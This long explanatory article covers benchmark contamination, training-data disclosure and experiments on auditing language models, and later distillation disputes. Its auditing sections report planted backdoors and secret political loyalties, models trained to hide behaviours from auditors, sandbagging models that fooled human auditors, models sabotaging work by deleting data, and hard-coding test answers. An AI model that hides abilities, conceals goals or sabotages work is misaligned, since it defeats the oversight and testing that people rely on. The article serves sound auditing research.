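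Shao and colleagues' explanation depends on clipping, the part of GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its increases, but it does stop its decreases at 0.72. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so clipping leaves common tokens with a net gain. On this account, the training strengthened habits the model already had. Qwen often worked problems out in computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

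Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Mathematical ability can't explain this, because it doesn't enable a model to work out how an unfinished question ends.

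Tests on newer problems supported the suspicion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released the model. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, training with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse.

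Another part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was too low rather than any learning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without Alibaba's standard chat format, and that much of the apparent progress only brought it back to that level. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a "spurious" prompt, without any training, improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

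In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the memorised answers. They copied activations from the version trained on spurious rewards into the original, one layer at a time, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower scores on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening certain components in those layers. Llama and Olmo 2 showed no such pattern. Although two of the eight authors work at Alibaba, the paper's evidence for a leak also comes from the model's behaviour and internals, not from a search of the training data.

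Leaked problems are probably not the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also gained from spurious rewards on two kinds of task, although it almost never writes code in its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that strong models can benefit from such rewards without any leak, because most of their answers are right, which means a coin toss rewards few wrong ones. It defends its own results by noting that its training problems don't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math, but this defence depends on how complete and accurate that list is. In its technical report, Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination on the MATH problems.

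The best evidence against a pure leak comes from Olmo, whose data anyone can inspect. Mao and colleagues compared a checkpoint from the end of Olmo 2's pre-training with one taken 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage that uses selected, more task-focused text. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on artificial problems. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both, the difference must lie in the models.

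Chance differences between runs strongly affect these averages. In the comparison with the 4.5-point average gain, one of the 16 runs raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80%. That run contributed 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total, and the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Mao and colleagues' finding of large gains on problems that never leaked is therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards don't reliably help. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. For Qwen on MATH-500, memorised problems and a poor starting prompt seem to explain much of the gain.

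Alibaba could answer much of this question by searching its training data for the 500 problems. Outside researchers needed a year of experiments to reach an answer that is only probable. The same problem affects safety research, much of which uses Qwen2.5. If a team trains the model with a new safety reward and its score on an old public test improves, the team can't be sure that the reward caused the improvement. To check, the team can train another copy with random rewards as a control, write new test questions, and repeat the experiment on a model whose training data is public.

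Ettinger and colleagues ran such a placebo test on Olmo 3 by training it with random rewards. None of its benchmark scores improved, which they took as evidence that the training data did not overlap significantly with the tests. Mao and colleagues' results make the check less convincing in both directions, since a model trained on uncontaminated data can improve, and most runs may show no improvement even when a few improve sharply. But readers who doubt the result can search Olmo 3's training data for the test questions.

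### Publishing a whole dataset

Full datasets are the most useful of these disclosures for research and the hardest to justify releasing. Most of the text belongs to other people, so a developer that publishes it distributes their work and shows them what they could sue over. The text may also contain personal details. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* mentions that the company may obtain personal data from freely available web pages. Those pages are already public, but a dataset puts them in one searchable place, and copies remain after someone deletes the original page.

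The Swiss project behind Apertus shows that a developer can reduce these problems. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes how the project kept to permissively licensed data, filtered out personal information and removed content from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including content archived as far back as 2013. The project also excluded about one token in 50 from the prediction targets during training, to keep the model from memorising long passages. These measures leave less text to train on, and a company can't apply them to a model it has already trained.

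Releasing ordinary web text carries less risk of misuse than releasing the documents a developer filters out. A collection of every document flagged as useful for biological weapons would save an attacker a lot of searching, so a developer could reasonably keep those documents private even if it released the rest. Competitors would gain more from knowing which pages the developer chose than from the pages, many of which they can collect themselves.

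A developer unwilling to release its data could still let researchers query it. They would submit a test question or a suspicious sentence and learn how often it appears and at which stage. That would have answered the question about MATH-500 without giving anybody a copy of the text. (Auditors have also used training data to track down a flaw that a developer had planted in a model on purpose.)

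### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, not the dataset itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and also covers open models, but developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

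Developers have to use the Commission's template to report the amount of data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets and web crawlers, and any use of customers' data or AI-generated text. They should also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, though small companies can list fewer. The Commission wrote the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets.

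OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on the form OpenAI filled in. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and doesn't specify the version. Under the most relevant domains, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" rather than specific domains. The entry on AI-generated data is more useful for safety research. It reveals that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training material, so anyone who knows of a flaw in those models has a reason to look for it in Astra.

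The Apertus summary uses the same form but gives a figure of 17 trillion tokens, names and links to its main datasets, and points to a complete list. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. On AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, Apertus 1.5 gets B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+. AIAL has now found 80 summaries, about twice as many as in early August, and believes 46 models still lack a required summary. In August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

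Even a perfect summary would have helped little with Qwen. Wu and colleagues suspected that the benchmark problems came from GitHub, where people store benchmarks along with their solutions. A list of domains could have confirmed that Alibaba scraped GitHub, but not that it had collected those particular files. The summaries do developers little commercial harm, but at this level of detail they are more useful for choosing questions than for answering them.

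### Filtering rules, rewards and settings

Developers can describe how they trained a model without releasing the training text. Filtering rules are a good candidate for disclosure because they affect what the model might know. OpenAI writes that it filtered Astra's data "for quality and safety", but a biosecurity researcher can't learn from this whether papers on dangerous viruses stayed in. A list of the excluded subjects, with an estimate of how much the filter missed, would raise no copyright or privacy problem and would help an attacker little. A developer can publish these safety rules while withholding its rules for selecting high-quality text, which are more valuable commercially because they help a competitor train a better model with the same computing power.

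Reward design may be the most useful thing to disclose after the data. As with RLHF, outsiders who know what a developer rewarded can predict which bad habits to test for. The instructions to raters contain no personal data and usually no third-party text. Disclosing a reward design has a commercial cost, because a competitor can adopt a good one much faster than it can build a dataset, but a developer can explain what it rewarded without releasing the software. Outsiders would still have to test the trained model, since training can change a model in ways the rewards don't favour, as it did when Qwen was trained with random rewards.

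Hyperparameters, such as the size of each update or the clipping limit, matter less for most safety questions, though the argument over clipping is an exception. Disclosing them carries no legal risk, but it saves competitors trial runs. A developer could release the relevant setting when a dispute depends on it, or once the model is out of date.

Releasing checkpoints carries much the same risks as releasing open weights. Early checkpoints have had no safety training, and a competitor could resume training from any of them. But a developer could run a fixed set of safety tests on its stored checkpoints and publish the scores. If a model began to deceive its testers halfway through reward training, outsiders would see when the deception started without receiving any weights.

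## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access to examine an AI system rigorously. Companies have an obvious reason to disagree, and Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than reading its source code. At least one professional auditor also disagreed with Casper and colleagues. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on the dispute. In most, they plant a flaw in a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and count how often the auditors find it.

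### The case against black-box audits, and a reply

Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of black-box audits. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can't study the parts of a system separately, for example the model without its filters. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A language model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable because they often don't match how it reached them. And auditors who find a failure learn little about how to repair it.

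White-box access also allows stronger attacks. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and can therefore search for failures much faster than by trial and error. Auditors without the weights can gain some of this advantage by running the search on an open model and trying the results on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

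Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, replied soon afterwards on her blog, mathbabe. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), she grants that black-box audits don't show which component failed or how to repair it, but denies that this is a flaw. She argues that if a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly, the auditor should establish that and leave the engineers to find out why. She would keep the two jobs separate because an auditor paid to fix problems might look only for fixable ones. She also doesn't mind how a system reasons, as long as it consistently passes a set of discrimination tests.

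O'Neil also says she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she collects all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. An ordinary API customer can't see these records, so they are a form of outside-the-box access, and she is defending a better-informed audit than the one Casper and colleagues criticise. With the right records, she could even catch a coding model that sabotages a single bank. But a model that nobody has used yet has no records, and it is most important to learn about a dangerous ability before release.

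### Where outputs are enough

Tests on narrow models, which take a fixed list of facts and return a number, support O'Neil's position. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict a patient's outcome from 25 facts, such as age and blood pressure. Liu and Yang then made 24 flawed copies of the models. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at a certain value.

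OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, without knowing which had flaws and with access only to their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but very small irregularities. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

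Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two of the unflawed neural networks. Its description of the networks then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights: once the auditor could run calculations and query the network, the weights added nothing measurable. Auditors can explore such a network thoroughly by varying a few inputs at a time, but they can't do that with a language model, which accepts any text.

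Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of access depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditor's size, how much of the target model it could see, and how many queries it could make.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Showing the auditor the model's internal layers reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

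The results were very different when the developer cheated by sometimes reporting the model's response to another input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen dishonest response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing the numerical score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. Audits like O'Neil's could miss this kind of cheating if the only records come from the company under audit.

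In the last task, the auditor had to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. It scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 example answers but no access to internal layers. Access to one layer raised the score to 0.92 with only 100 examples and to 0.98 with 3,000, while access to deeper layers raised scores very little.

These scores were for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, where the model had instructions to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and on one kind the auditor did no better than guessing. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditor had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. Auditors of a new model won't have labelled examples of the lies that worry them most, so the 0.67 average is probably the better guide to a real audit.

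### AuditBench

An auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditors can discover an unknown behaviour, using 56 models built for the purpose. Each model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that was given one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or expressing scepticism when someone mentions a specific AI law. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

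The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with the target, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, each with 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in total per configuration.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Runs that found the behaviour |
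|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The target continues raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefill | The target continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads tests that another automated auditor ran | 30.9% |
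| Honesty steering | A change to the target's activations pushes it towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the assisted tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the results to the investigator. These tools work because training a model not to confess mostly affects what it writes as an assistant. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the helper made it write users' messages, it repeatedly wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, whereas no white-box tool helped with this behaviour.

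These tools count as black-box, but many API customers can't use them. Anthropic's newest models no longer support prefill. The other two tools require control over the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, which chat APIs normally add themselves. The closest estimate of what an outsider could achieve on a current commercial model is therefore the 35.5% for ordinary chat, well below the 58.0% for the best black-box tool.

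The white-box tools had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations. Against the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points compared with chat alone. In some cases they helped a lot. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, and an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the assisted black-box tools each raised it to 15.

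Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Suppose that a tool reveals a behaviour 90% of the time, but the investigator uses it in only a third of runs and draws the right conclusion from it 60% of the time. The tool then leads to a discovery in

0.90 × 0.33 × 0.60 ≈ 18%

of runs. Those numbers are invented, but the first problem was just as severe in the experiment: in two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never tried it.

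Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator also failed to understand good evidence. When one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

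The poor results of white-box tools may therefore reflect the particular tools tested more than the value of access to activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better honesty-steering tool. With it, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% with the original version. This roughly matches assisted text completion, which reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups of models. However, the document-trained models are easier to audit, and the comparison leaves out the conversation-trained models, on which the original white-box tools helped little.

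### A hidden loyalty

Many of AuditBench's behaviours appear often enough in ordinary conversation for a patient auditor to notice them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary conversation. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favour one political figure in a harmful way when a conversation met a narrow condition. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

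Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques, including direct questions, prefill and raw text completion. They repeated the audit with different amounts of prior knowledge. The table adds up their results for the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 |
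| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that triggers the loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | As level 2, plus who benefits | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both the condition and who benefits | A check on a known flaw, so not comparable |

Even at the fourth level, under 5% of responses revealed the loyalty. Direct questions to the middle-sized model worked best, revealing it in 5 of 30 attempts. The exact rates are uncertain because each technique used only ten prompts, with three responses to each. But the rates of zero also held for four other versions of the middle-sized model.

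An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty could in principle test every combination of beneficiary and condition. With 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 200,000 audits. Even an auditor who guessed the right pair would need a baseline for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditing tool, with full knowledge of the loyalty, the trained models displayed it in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before it had any loyalty training. Outsiders seldom have a version of a commercial model from before such training to check for false alarms like this.

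These results support Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough. They don't show that white-box access would have been enough, because Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods. Lamerton and Roger think such methods may work better, since simple probes have detected other models with hidden triggers.

### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test, could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that AISI ran with two partners to see whether people could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and the other three were honest. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

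In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use white-box probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers.

Cedar fooled them because the first team had trained it to copy the token probabilities of a real, weaker model, so it made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, for instance, it missed some and answered 8, but with the password it correctly answered 11. The first team had also given some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, and these habits made two honest models look suspicious.

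The probes had correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms over the odd habits, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Human auditors, like the AI investigator in AuditBench, can thus have good evidence and still fail to reach the correct conclusion.

For the second phase, the auditors got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer to one test question restored its full ability, and the auditors correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also judged one of the honest models correctly. But they reversed their earlier, correct judgment of Oak, the other sandbagger. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the auditors ran out of time to fine-tune it on those. Later analysis suggests that doing so would have exposed the sandbagging. In total, they judged two of the five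 models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

The game is good evidence that reading outputs can fail against a model built to deceive. It is weaker evidence about how much each kind of access helps, because the auditors had white-box probes from the start and the second phase gave them more time as well as fine-tuning. The game also had only one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model.

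Fine-tuning seems better at restoring hidden abilities than at detecting sandbagging. It restored the hidden ability in every case when the training example came from the task in question, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. An outsider could do the same through a fine-tuning API.

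Auditors may also be able to use fine-tuning when they don't know what a model is hiding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know its trigger and the examples don't closely resemble it. The method still needs to be compared with other auditing tools.

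### What auditors gain from training data

Few experiments have tested outside-the-box access. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports one, which tested how well a company that sells fine-tuning could catch customers who misuse it. Claude Sonnet 4 audited 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models, eight from known attacks and five harmless. When the auditor could only question each model and its original version, its AUROC was 0.563, hardly better than guessing. When it could only read the training examples, its AUROC was 0.849.

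Questions alone worked badly because many of the attacked models looked safe until someone used the right trigger. Some gave harmful answers only to requests written in a secret code. An auditor with the training data could learn the code from the examples and write its questions in it. API users struggle to find hidden triggers because they don't know what to type, and training data helps with that problem.

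More access did not always improve the audit. Letting the auditor question the models as well as read the data lowered its AUROC to 0.788, while adding a safety test that it could adapt to what it had read raised the AUROC to 0.865. This was partly because an auditor with more tools also found slight weaknesses in the harmless models and rated them as risky. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the auditor with all its tools caught 56.2% of attacks, compared with 23.1% from the data alone and 1.4% from questions alone.

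Lamerton and Roger also found training data more revealing than the model. They mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into ordinary conversations, then had an AI monitor rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The count was three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These counts are very small, but the monitor did several times better than random selection in each case.

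The figures measure precision, the share of alarms that were genuine. The monitor probably missed at least half of the poisoned examples, since a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13, and the monitor gave its highest rating to five. One genuine alarm is enough to start an investigation, so the misses matter less than they might seem to. Questioning the same models had produced no evidence unless the auditor already knew who benefited.

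An earlier auditing game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, supports the same conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. Because only one team failed, differences in skill or luck could explain the result.

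All of this evidence comes from small training datasets. An auditor can have a model read every line of a fine-tuning dataset, which is how Egler and colleagues caught an attack that hid a few bad examples among many good ones. Reading the trillions of tokens used in pre-training would be a very different task. Some harmful data also looks innocent. For example, a model can pick up bad behaviour from lists of numbers that a misaligned model wrote, which was the attack Egler and colleagues' auditor caught least often.

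### How much depends on the auditor

Poor results in these experiments may be due to weak investigators as much as to limited access. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not learned to hide it. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three. A human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

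Both had the same evidence. The automated auditor had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but overlooked it when combining thousands of results, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. AuditBench used an automated investigator throughout, so a skilled person with the same tools might have found more. That person might also have made better use of the white-box tools, which would change the comparison between kinds of access.

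Small changes in what an automated auditor is given can also alter its findings. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test how readily models cheat on impossible programming tasks, scoring the cheating from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, giving the auditor some real software to make its scenarios more convincing cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it records of the model's behaviour on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1.

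In the second result, the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a clear description of how to provoke cheating, which was already public. Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, and this produced most of the increase seen with the developer's internal test records. The result is therefore weaker evidence for outside-the-box access than it first appears, although such records are the kind of thing auditors ask for. For two other kinds of misbehaviour, neither the software nor the records had a consistent effect.

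Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they would be on natural flaws. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, however, may have been unusually hard to catch. The first team trained them directly to underperform, so they could do it without planning it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have seen it.

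None of these experiments gave auditors the activations of a leading commercial model. Goyal and colleagues' method could measure how much such access helps auditors, but running it requires every level of access to the model, as well as copies with known flaws. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the comparison itself or give outsiders the access to run it.

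## What competitors gain from each kind of disclosure

Developers often justify limits on outside access by citing competition. OpenAI did so when it withheld the design of GPT-4, and Anthropic cited distillation when it restricted the encrypted copies of Claude's reasoning. Competitors gain a lot from some disclosures and probably very little from others, though hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

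### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. A competitor can do this through an ordinary API. It writes prompts for tasks the student does badly, such as repairing software, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the repaired code. Then it fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest. For every token in a saved answer, the training software looks up the probability p that the student gave that token, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

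−ln p.

A competitor can use another model's outputs to train its own model, called the student, to predict each token of those outputs. The training loss for a token is the negative natural log of the probability the student gave it, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.1 for 90%. The student therefore learns most where it would have written something different. The competitor then tests the student and writes more prompts for whatever it still gets wrong.

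A competitor that trains a student model on another model's outputs gains more from raw reasoning than from final answers. If the question is 17 × 24, the final answer gives the student only the number 408. The reasoning might show that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408, and the student can reuse those steps on other numbers. Suppose the student is right 10% of the time when it jumps straight to the answer, but gets each of the three steps right 95% of the time when it writes them out. Once it has learned to write out the steps, it will be right about 0.95³, or 86%, of the time.

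Hiding a model's raw reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A competitor can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so its model improves without imitating Claude's text.

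### From copied style to copied skill

The first cheap imitations of OpenAI's models looked better than they were. In March 2023, a Stanford team fine-tuned Meta's smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to create Alpaca. The examples cost under $500 and the training under $100, and Alpaca seemed to behave much like the OpenAI model.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained a range of models, with up to 13 billion weights, to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and how it follows instructions, and they remained well behind on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model. They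 added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write training examples.

By 2025 anyone could download a strong base model, and some reasoning models showed their full reasoning. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used both for their paper *s1*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning raised the number of problems the model solved from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 8 to 15 out of 30. The model solved 17 when the software stopped it from finishing its reasoning too soon.

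A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to make better use of what it had learned in pre-training. It may also have seen some of the problems before, as a related Qwen model apparently had.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model contains a more informative comparison, again on Qwen2.5-32B. One copy, trained with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, solved 47.0% of the AIME problems on average. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared mostly with R1, solved 72.6%. R1, which has about 20 times as many weights, solved 79.8%. For a company with a mid-sized base model, good reasoning examples were therefore more useful than a long training run of its own.

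DeepSeek owned the teacher model and had all its raw reasoning. American companies now hide most of their models' raw reasoning, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much less a student model learns from summaries or from reasoning that the teacher reconstructs afterwards.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

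Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It accuses seven companies and counts exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
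| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. One company, which Anthropic does not name, tried a different way of extracting the reasoning in each of over 12,000 requests, then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers.

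The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, and a single programming task can take a model hundreds of exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic writes that its own research found distillation can deliver "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. The company also has an interest in the matter, because it sells Claude and supports limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check the account data behind its accusations, although it says other companies saw some of the same activity.

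In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported the accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't quantify either saving.

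The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Buying the data would not have changed the figure much. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for the output of o1, its most expensive reasoning model at the time, so even ten billion tokens would have cost $600,000. Producing equally good data without a teacher might have cost far more, but nobody outside DeepSeek can estimate how much.

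The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though their web data would have included some text written by AI.

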